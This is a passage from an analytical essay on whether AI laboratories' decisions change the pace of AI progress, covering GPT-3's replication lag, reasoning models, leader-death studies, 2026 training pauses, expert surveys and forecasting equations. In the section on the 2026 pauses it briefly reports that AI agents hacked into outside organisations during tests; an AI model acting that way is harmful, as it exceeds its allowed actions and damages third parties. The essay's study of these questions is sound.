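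Keller gives a different reply in *Water Above the Ocean*, while agreeing that technology largely determines what a society is like. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever people put in its way. Keller answers that water can stay frozen on a mountain for a very long time, and that the route matters even when the destination is fixed. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent gradually, while in India millions of people lost their homes. By the same reasoning, those who speed up AI give society less time to prepare, and can't excuse themselves by saying it would have come anyway.

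Barnett and colleagues have little to say against this, because they accept that people can delay a technology. Choices matter even if they can only delay a technology and not prevent it, because a delay of ten years would make a great difference to anyone trying to prepare.

### When competition makes a technology hard to resist

Barnett and colleagues make their strongest claim about technologies that give a quick and overwhelming advantage. They argue that Americans could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, whereas nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, many others could have built them, and South Africa dismantled its own, which weakens the example.

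The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more careful account in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argues that economic and military competition pushes societies onto similar paths, a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. People can use a technology in many ways or refuse it, but those who refuse something that makes their rivals richer or stronger tend to fall behind, and must eventually copy the rivals or lose to them. This implies that people have more freedom where competition is weak. It also helps explain why historians tend to see choices when they study a few years closely and trends when they survey centuries.

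Japan illustrates the effect of competition. Its rulers restricted foreign trade and contact for two centuries while no strong power challenged them, but began buying Western ships and guns soon after an American squadron arrived in 1853.

But competition can only favour a technology that somebody has already tried. Before 2020, a company that chose not to train a very large language model lost nothing, because no competitor had one. After OpenAI published GPT-3 in May of that year, that choice became riskier. Dafoe's mechanism therefore better explains why other laboratories followed than why one went first.

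### GPT-3 and its successors

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3's rivals caught up. The report covers nine models, including GPT-3, and draws on interviews and correspondence with about 30 experts.

The main barrier to reproducing GPT-3 was access to compute. Cottier estimates that a typical project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to reproduce the model and failed, apparently because it lacked chips. The next barrier was a shortage of engineers who knew how to train models of that size. Google and DeepMind already had enough chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they held back because they did not yet know how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale.

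How long the rivals took depends on which events one compares:

- from the publication of GPT-3 to the completion of Gopher, a better model by DeepMind: 7 months
- from the completion of GPT-3 to the completion of Gopher: about 14 months
- from the publication of GPT-3 to the publication of Gopher: 19 months
- from the publication of GPT-3 to that of OPT-175B, Meta's deliberate copy: 23 months

The first three figures differ because both companies held back their papers. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before it published. He allows three months for testing the model and writing the paper, so OpenAI could have published about four months sooner. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 and published a year later, so with the same allowance its delay was about nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly to slow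 the spread of powerful models.

The figure for Meta is misleading in another way. Meta developed and trained OPT-175B in only 78 days, so most of the 23 months had passed before it started. The gap depended more on when Meta decided to copy GPT-3 than on how hard it was to copy.

Cottier also estimated that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months. He began by combining three estimates of when experts in early 2020 would have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute.

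| Basis of the estimate | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | 25 | 30% |
| The same growth, for a model with ten times the average compute | 2 | 50% |
| A researcher's remark that GPT-3 moved others forward by about a year | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier lowered it to six months, partly because a former Google engineer had told him that GPT-3 was impressive but not surprising, and partly because leading developers had been taking more interest in such models since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans. He did not go below six months because Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher who worked on Gopher, told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

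The result is an educated guess. The 25 months is itself an average of five trend lines, one of which put a model of GPT-3's size as late as October 2026. The estimate given the most weight relies on a chart that Cottier read by eye. The interval is more informative than the central figure, and it includes both almost no effect and an effect of a year and a half.

### How long rivals take now

Rivals now catch up faster. They needed eleven months to match GPT-4, but between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead on the ECI changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted seven weeks. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Other developers adopted reasoning models soon after OpenAI introduced them.

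These figures are imprecise. The best score on the index has risen by about 13 points a year since GPT-4, so four months of progress amounts to only 4 or 5 points, while the 90% interval for GPT-4's score alone spans 9 points. An average over many models is more reliable than any single comparison. But some of the 17 changes of leader probably reflect noise in the scores, in which case the typical leader stayed ahead for longer than seven weeks.

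Open developers also get help from the companies they are trying to catch up with. They can read what these companies publish, try their products and sometimes train on their models' answers. The four-month lag therefore measures how far behind open developers are when they have someone to follow, and they might be much slower without that help.

A company that takes the lead after seven weeks must have started work on its model before it saw the one it overtook, because building a copy takes longer than that. OpenAI took about seven months to release GPT-4 after finishing its training, and Meta spent 78 days on even a simple copy of GPT-3 before anyone tested it.

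### Why a replication lag is not a counterfactual delay

A replication lag is a difference between two dates that really occurred. A counterfactual delay compares the leader's date with the date at which somebody else would have succeeded if the leader had never done so. If the same follower would have come next in either case, then

counterfactual delay = replication lag + speed-up,

where the speed-up is how much sooner the follower succeeded because the leader went first. It is negative if the leader slowed the follower down.

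Followers can gain time when they copy a published method, when they learn that a result is possible, and when their managers become more willing to pay for the work. For GPT-3, copying the details was probably the least important of these for the largest companies. Rethink Priorities estimates that publishing all the training settings saves a copier about 8% of the compute. DeepMind and Google gained much more from learning that a very large model was worth building.

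The lag between a leader and its rivals can understate the leader's effect. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. If the news of GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, it would otherwise have finished 13 months after GPT-3, nearly twice the actual lag. Using Cottier's interval for the speed-up, the delay without that news would have been between 8 and 25 months.

Cottier's own estimate is smaller: if OpenAI had not published, he thinks another developer would have either built a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discovered the scaling laws behind it after about six months. That is plausible for the scaling laws but less plausible for the model, because DeepMind took seven months to build one even after reading OpenAI's paper.

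The lag can also overstate the leader's effect if a rival was already at work. Suppose a leader releases a model in January, and a rival is on course to release an equivalent one in March. The rival decides that a second such model would attract little attention, so it trains a larger one instead and releases it in September. The replication lag is eight months. Without the leader, the rival would have released its original model in March, so the counterfactual delay is only two months and the speed-up is minus six months. Cottier thought it less likely than not that a rival had held back a similar model because of GPT-3, since no comparable paper appeared in the following six months.

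Release dates can mislead even without such a drastic change of plans. Claude reached outside users more than three months after ChatGPT, but Anthropic had trained it well before then, so the lag shows how long the company took to release a chatbot rather than to become able to build one.

Removing one release in 2025 or 2026 would probably have delayed its capabilities by about the observed lag, because the next leader's model was already under way. Removing a whole laboratory for several years could have caused a longer delay, because its earlier releases may also have sped up its rivals. Suppose each of its last four releases sped them up by three months, and the gains added up. Without the laboratory, the rivals would be a year further behind. With the observed seven-week lag added, the latest capability would arrive about 14 months later than it did. The true figure would probably be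 lower, since the gains may overlap and other companies would have hired some of the laboratory's researchers.

Periods of secrecy give a partial check on such estimates, because rivals can't copy or react to a model they don't know about. As far as Cottier could tell, nobody else trained a model like GPT-3 during the seven months OpenAI kept it secret, even though rivals had some help from the scaling laws OpenAI published in January 2020. If OpenAI had never trained GPT-3, and its researchers had not built the same thing elsewhere, the first such model would therefore have arrived at least seven months later than it did. A rival could have trained one without ever disclosing it, but a company that had beaten OpenAI would have had a strong reason to say so afterwards.

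## Trend breaks, pauses and the loss of key people

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-3 was in effect an accidental experiment. Economists look for accidents like this that remove a person or a decision for reasons unrelated to the trend they are studying, and then check whether the trend changes. The reasons have to be unrelated because organisations also cancel projects that have stopped working. Progress may well be slow after such a cancellation, but it would have been slow without it.

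### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005) used this design in *Do Leaders Matter?* to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. Simply comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading, because growth affects who is in power. American presidents are more likely to win re-election during a boom, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken therefore studied only leaders who died in office from natural causes or in accidents. They found 57 suitable cases between 1945 and 2000, and compared average growth in the five years before each death with the average in the five years after.

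They had no reason to expect growth to fall. The death of a good leader should lower it and the death of a bad one should raise it, and the average change was in fact close to zero (−0.1 percentage points a year). What matters is whether growth changes more than usual, in either direction. If leaders make no difference, the variance of the change is 2σ²/T, where σ² is the variance of annual growth and T is the number of years in each average. If they do make a difference, it is

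2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ),

where θ is the effect on annual growth of a one-standard-deviation difference in the quality of leaders, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of a leader and that of the successor.

Jones and Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office and found that the variance of changes in economic growth around their deaths was 31% higher than usual. They compared average growth over the five years before and after each death. If annual growth has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points and the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated, the result implies that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is a very large effect. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death. When Jones and Olken moved all the dates back by five or six years as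 a check, the effect disappeared.

The estimate rises to 2.1 points for autocrats, while democratic leaders have no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effect is strongest where there are no political parties or legislature to restrain them. By analogy, one person's judgement should matter most in a laboratory where nobody can overrule it. But the analogy is loose, since a laboratory, unlike a country, can recruit its next leader from a competitor.

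The design is much better at showing that leaders matter in general than at showing which ones did. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. The formula also shows that a real effect can go unnoticed when successors closely resemble their predecessors, because ρ is near 1 and the second term almost vanishes, or when growth is very erratic, because the first term is much larger than the second. Both problems arise with AI laboratories, which have close rivals and noisy test scores.

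### Scientists who died early

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 leading academics who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After a death, the star's collaborators published 5–8% less on average, adjusted for quality, and their output did not recover. This is a substantial loss from the death of one colleague, and it doesn't include the work the star would have done. But the collaborators still maintained more than 90% of their output on average.

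The effect on a whole field can be different. Inside Higher Ed describes a later study, by Azoulay and co-authors, of 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. After the death, former collaborators published less in the scientist's field, but outsiders published more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Some outsiders had apparently stayed away while the scientist was alive. A prominent researcher, like a leading laboratory, can therefore speed up some people's work and hold back that of others, and the net effect on the field may be small even if the researcher's own contribution was large.

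A comparable study of AI researchers could use moves between employers, but these are much less informative than deaths. Researchers choose when to move, and may leave because a project is failing or a rival is pulling ahead. They also stay in the field. Dario Amodei and several others who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI still built GPT-4 first, which suggests that it could replace them, but the first model to match GPT-4 was Anthropic's. We can't tell from the best score at each date what would have happened if the group had stayed at OpenAI or left AI altogether. A refused visa or a long illness would be a better test, because neither depends on how well a laboratory's models perform.

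### The acceleration of 2024

One can also start from a change in the trend and look for the decision that might have caused it. The clearest change in the ECI came in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the top score rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration, though the interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1.

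The estimated date of the bend seems too early for the usual explanation, reasoning models. Its 90% interval ends on 19 August 2024, and OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. The mismatch probably comes from the requirement that the two lines meet. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. On the day o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points higher, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the slower rate. A method that allows no jump can reach the higher line only by starting the bend too early. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model.

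Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible growth curves by how well each predicts later data. A pair of separate lines did best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for. The essay *General capability* raises the more basic objection that the spacing of ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, so equal steps on the index are not necessarily equal steps in ability. The acceleration is real for mathematics and programming, but its size is uncertain and it may not extend to every kind of task.

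The break also doesn't isolate the effect of one decision. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months developers began to use more compute at inference and to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards good results. OpenAI also released o1-preview because the method had worked, so the timing was not accidental, unlike that of a leader's heart attack.

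Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, tries to measure the gain from the method itself. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating the test scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pre-training compute, then used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o, the likely basis of o1, would have needed to match o1's score. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's actual pre-training compute. Across several tests and models from two companies, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

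A comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without "extended thinking" suggested that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, so each would account for a factor of about three. The longer reasoning takes much more compute to run, since it made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer. By contrast, Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they studied probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on, so any leading laboratory would have had enough compute to use the method once it knew what to do.

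### How close the other laboratories were

Rivals followed OpenAI within months. The scores below are Epoch AI's.

| Release | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 135.8 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 139.7 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 141.8 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 |

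DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and scored higher. Google overtook the full o1 after 104 days. As with GPT-3, these lags don't show how long DeepSeek and Google would have taken without OpenAI, but there is some evidence of what DeepSeek was doing in the meantime.

In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1. It released a public preview of a reasoning model in November. According to Ho and Berg, it also used an early version of R1 to help train its ordinary model V3, which came out on 26 December. DeepSeek therefore had a working reasoning model well before January. Compute was not much of an obstacle either. Epoch AI estimates that turning V3 into R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of what V3 itself needed.

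*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds ways to reduce the compute it needs, usually by a factor of about 1.2 but "every once in a while" by about 10. Amodei heads a competitor of OpenAI and DeepSeek, so he had a reason to play down what they had done. But if he is right, a tenfold gain at one company doesn't show that the company was irreplaceable, since its rivals were making discoveries of their own.

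The best argument for OpenAI's importance is that it made the result public. Its o1 announcement included charts showing that scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. DeepSeek had a reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, but perhaps not the confidence to build its next flagship model around it. DeepMind had hesitated similarly before GPT-3.

Several groups seem to have been close to developing reasoning models when OpenAI did it first. Without OpenAI, the shift would probably have come four months to a year later, which is still a large effect. If reasoning models had started six months later and then improved at the same rate, the top score at any later date would have been about 7 points lower, unless laboratories had used the extra time to improve something else.

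### The pauses of 2026

The interruptions of 2026 come closer to the economists' design, because they were made for security reasons, not for lack of money or ideas. AI agents had hacked into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

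The timing of pauses depends partly on progress, since more capable models can cause more serious incidents. Pauses are therefore more likely when progress is fast, which would tend to hide their effect.

The top scores don't show a slowdown. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted about 165 for a new record on 3 September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 166, and 169 after a later revision of the index. For November the line predicted about 168, with a 90% interval up to 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. But Astra was so close to release in August that the pause can hardly have lowered its score much, and Fable 5.2 came from a competitor to which OpenAI's September pause did not apply.

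Progress inside Anthropic seems to have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff, from August to October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Whatever Anthropic paused, it kept completing large training runs. Three unreleased models finished training, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. Anthropic also did not slow down when Amodei called on the industry to do so on 12 September.

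METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It also reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models.

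Public scores are compatible with the finding but don't establish it. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Most of the difference depends on Fable 5 alone, because the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, was only 16 points a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

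The acceleration makes the effect of the pauses harder to judge, because the old trend is no longer a good estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without them. The pauses could have delayed Anthropic by several weeks and still left it ahead of any forecast based on 2025.

### How long a pause must last to show

Even with a steady trend, a two-week pause would be too short to detect in the index. At 15 points a year, two weeks of progress is about 0.6 points, and revisions of the index often change a score by more than that. Between two of Epoch AI's tables, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 0.9 points and GPT-5.2's rose by 1.3.

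New records also scatter around the trend. On 3 September 2026, the lower end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record was 3.3 points below the trend line, or about 12 weeks of progress at 14 points a year. A record would have to fall at least that far below the line before one could say with any confidence that something had slowed progress, and about one record in twenty would fall that far by chance. The table gives the expected shortfall for pauses of different lengths, if nobody makes up the lost time.

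| Length of pause | All developers stop completely | All developers do half their usual work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 12 weeks | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 26 weeks | 7.0 points | 3.5 points |

An industry-wide pause would therefore have to last about three months to show in the next record, or about six if it stopped only half the work. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and stopped only part of the company's training.

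Waiting for more records is of limited help. The 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 typically scored a little over a point above or below the trend line, so an average of six later records would be steadier than any one of them. But the slope of the line is uncertain, and the error grows the further the line is extended. A rough calculation suggests that six records would reveal a complete stop of about seven weeks, if the scores were exact. Records have come about every seven or eight weeks, so collecting six would take most of a year, during which much else would change.

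If only one company pauses, even a very long pause may have no visible effect on the top score. In July 2026, Anthropic's best model had a score of 162.5 and OpenAI's best had 161.7. If Anthropic had stopped work, OpenAI would have needed only about three weeks at the usual pace to reach the same level, and the top score would then have continued to rise. In Jones and Olken's formula, this corresponds to ρ close to 1, because the successor is almost as good as the leader. A lone pause would lower the top score by more only if the rivals also slowed down, for instance because they had relied on the leader to show them what works.

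Large changes also take time to show. In September 2024, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next non-reasoning record was almost 138, so o1-preview and o1-mini, which scored 136 and 137, still fit the old trend. Only the full o1, three months later, was clearly above it. The lack of a visible dip after the 2026 pauses is therefore very weak evidence that laboratory decisions don't affect progress.

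A laboratory's internal records would allow a much better test, because they would show which training runs stopped, for how long, and whether the researchers and chips moved to other projects. If a company paused some projects and let similar ones continue, a researcher with the kind of access METR had could compare the two groups directly. This would show how much the pause delayed the company's own work, but not how soon a rival would have made the same progress.

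## Expert surveys and simulated alternatives

Outsiders rarely see a laboratory's internal records, but they can ask researchers in the field what would have happened with more expensive chips or fewer people. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Its questionnaires have included five questions about the inputs to AI research. Each asks respondents to imagine about half as much of one input, usually over the past decade, and to estimate how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected. The table gives the imagined alternatives and the median answers from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

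| Input | Imagined alternative | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cost of computing falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Training data | Half as much effort to enlarge datasets and make them available | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress, for instance because insights come half as often | 50% |
| Funding | Half the budget in universities and companies | 35% |
| Researchers | Half as many people of the same quality | 25% |

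For the 2022 edition of the survey, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from two conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. The questions date from the 2016 edition, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors that year, and 352 took part.

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents out of 18,459 people with working email addresses (15%), though each saw only some of the questions (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that hardware again ranked as the most important input and researcher effort as one of the least important. Algorithms, which had tied for second place in 2022, joined researcher effort at the bottom. Grace and colleagues note that the five inputs received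 fairly similar answers, which they take as evidence against the common belief that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

### What the answers can show

The five medians for 2022 can consistently add up to 220%, because each answer estimates causal strength in Northcott's sense, and such strengths can total more than 100%. But some of the individual answers are hard to reconcile with the known trends. If capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues roughly found, then halving one factor's growth on that scale can directly remove at most half of the progress, and only if that factor caused all of it. A 50% loss from slower algorithmic progress would therefore mean that compute contributed nothing, and a 60% loss from slower hardware progress is above the maximum.

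Indirect effects could explain some of this. If chips had been more expensive, companies might have bought fewer of them, run fewer experiments and found fewer new methods. Respondents may also have measured progress differently, for example by counting useful products, many of which would not exist if AI capabilities had stopped slightly short of the level they need.

The two questions also imagine changes of very different sizes. In the hardware question, computing ends up four times as expensive as it really was. In the funding question, every budget is halved, which has a much smaller effect on a long exponential trend. Training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023. With half the budget at the end, it would still have grown about 500,000-fold, which is 95% of the actual growth on a logarithmic scale. The median answer of 35% therefore implies either that money matters mostly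 in ways other than buying training compute, or that respondents weren't thinking in logarithms. Hardware may rank above funding partly because the hardware question imagines a larger change.

Some respondents evidently misread the questions. Grace and colleagues received many more answers of exactly 0% or 100% than they expected. Also, half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, so they had no first-hand experience of most of the decade they were judging.

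The survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) found that 51.2% of participants thought unlimited computing resources would at least double the rate of progress. But when CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers what limited their own choice of projects, more named talent than computing resources. Both can be true, because a researcher with enough chips for a modest project may mainly need a good colleague, even if the whole field would have been much worse off had chips stayed expensive.

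AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a response rate of 10%. It also reports two findings that bear on how far to trust such surveys. The typical date was 2042 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2098 for machines that can do every job, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples.

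The missing respondents may well hold different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier laboratories. Laboratory staff know more than academics about how their employers use chips and people, but they also have a stronger motive to believe that their own work matters.

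The surveys are best used as a record of what AI researchers believe about the causes of progress. Respondents roughly agreed in both 2022 and 2023 that hardware mattered most, and that consistency gives their view some weight, but the percentages are not measurements. All five questions concern the whole field. Nobody asked what would have happened if OpenAI alone had halved its budget, so the answers are little help in judging whether any single laboratory was important.

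### The equation behind the forecasts

Forecasting models replace guesses of this kind with equations. Modellers change one input, run the equations again and compare the two results. For algorithmic progress, many models use some version of

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β),

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is the total research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes parameter". A positive β means that further improvements become harder to find as methods improve.

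Research input combines compute and labour. A common formula is

R = [½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is the compute available for research and L is research labour, which includes AI systems that do researchers' work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, extra labour helps less and less, and at 0 the scarcer input alone determines how much research gets done, much as a second driver is no use without a second car.

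For example, suppose every quantity starts at 1, and training compute, research compute and research labour all grow fourfold a year. With λ = ½, β = 1 and θ = ln 2, methods become twice as efficient every year. After three years, methods are 8 times as efficient and training compute is 64 times as large, so effective compute has grown 512-fold.

In the next scenario, both kinds of compute grow twofold a year instead of fourfold, which is half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Research labour still grows fourfold a year because AI systems take over more of the work. The table shows the results for easy substitution (σ = 2) and poor substitution (σ = 0.5).

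| | No slowdown | Easy substitution | Poor substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research input after 3 years | 64 | 29 | 14 |
| Efficiency of methods after 3 years | 8.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Delay until methods are 8 times as efficient | none | 5 months | 10 months |
| Delay until effective compute has grown 512-fold | none | 21 months | 26 months |

Poor substitution doubles the delay in methods, but it adds only five months to the delay in effective compute. Most of that delay comes directly from smaller training runs. Even if methods had kept improving at their old pace, effective compute would have reached the 512-fold mark 18 months late.

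The example assumes that labour is plentiful. If research labour had only been doubling every year while compute grew fourfold, the result would reverse. The same slowdown would lower research input after three years from 29 to 8 with easy substitution, but only from 14 to 8 with poor substitution. Slower compute growth does less harm when labour is the bottleneck and compute can't replace it. A forecaster therefore needs to know which input is scarce as well as the value of σ.

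### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whether AI systems could speed up research without more chips depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made a first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research. Their baseline model implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. Their alternative model, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, gives a σ of about 0.

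The disagreement comes from what counts as a unit of compute. Economists can infer an elasticity from how firms respond to prices. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r),

where w is the wage of a researcher and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages rise fourfold relative to the price of compute and that laboratories respond by giving each researcher 16 times as much of it. The estimate of σ is ln 16 / ln 4, or 2, so laboratories seem to be replacing people with chips quite easily.

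But suppose the largest training runs also became 16 times bigger over the same period, and that a new method has to be tested near full scale. Each researcher can then run the same number of useful experiments as before, but each experiment costs four times as much relative to a researcher, since it needs 16 times the compute at a quarter of the relative price. The same purchases as in the previous calculation now give an estimate of 0 for σ, because laboratories kept the ratio of experiments to researchers constant despite a large change in relative price.

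Other evidence doesn't settle which calculation is more accurate. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support the alternative, because the transformer's benefits were much larger at scale and small tests would have understated them. But Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied would have fitted under a tight cap on compute, which supports the baseline. Different kinds of research probably have different elasticities. Researchers probably need only one chip to find a faster way to organise a calculation, but they may need a large cluster to learn whether a new training method remains stable in a very large model.

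Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are limited, particularly on wages and research compute. The companies also chose their own mix of people and chips, so the estimates may reflect changes in strategy as well as responses to prices. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, which would be better evidence, although no company is likely to vary its largest training runs at random.

### How slower compute would delay longer tasks

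Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the same kind of reasoning to the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Their central result is

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) · future compute growth.

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If compute stops growing, so does the time horizon. Algorithmic progress has no separate term, so it must slow down in step with compute. This assumption is much stricter than the one in the worked example above, where labour allowed methods to keep improving.

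They estimated the historical ratio from OpenAI's models alone, because OpenAI had the most data on both quantities. For the future, they used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate. The slowdown they study is therefore partly a laboratory decision, or at least a plan that OpenAI could revise if investors offered it more money.

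They found longer delays for longer tasks. Suppose the time horizon doubles three times a year and compute growth halves after two years. A horizon 64 times today's takes six doublings, so it arrives after two years, with no delay. A horizon 512 times today's arrives after four years instead of three, and one 4,096 times today's after six years instead of four. The delays are also longer for 80% reliability than for 50%. The tasks models can do at 80% reliability are shorter than those they can do at 50%, so they reach any given length later and spend more of the wait in the slow period.

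Using only OpenAI's data simplifies the estimate but weakens it as a causal claim about one company. OpenAI's past gains depended partly on ideas from elsewhere, such as the transformer, so the ratio overstates how much OpenAI's own compute contributed. If OpenAI slowed its spending and its rivals did not, it could still use what they published. The formula is more plausible for an industry-wide slowdown.

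### Where a laboratory's decision enters

Models can share an equation for research and still treat decisions very differently. *GATE* assumes a single ideal investor, so it can represent a decision to hold back only as a departure from the best spending path, for instance if a government imposed a lower one. The model can then show what the whole economy would lose by spending less, but not what would change if one company held back.

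The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that updated its model in 2026, instead estimates the pace of the leading AI project. This makes a decision easier to represent, because a forecaster can give that project fewer chips or researchers and see how much later it reaches a milestone. But the result is only the leader's delay. Treating it as the world's delay assumes that no other project could take the leader's place, which is the point in dispute.

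Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, concentrate on the effect of AI on its own development. Better methods affect the pace of research directly, and they also produce more capable AI systems, which then help with research. The strength of the second loop is the product of two elasticities: how much better methods raise capability, and how much capability speeds up research. As an illustration, let a 1% improvement in methods directly raise the pace of further improvement by 0.3%. Let it also raise capability by 0.8%, and let each 1% of capability speed up research by 0.5%. The total elasticity is

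0.3 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.7.

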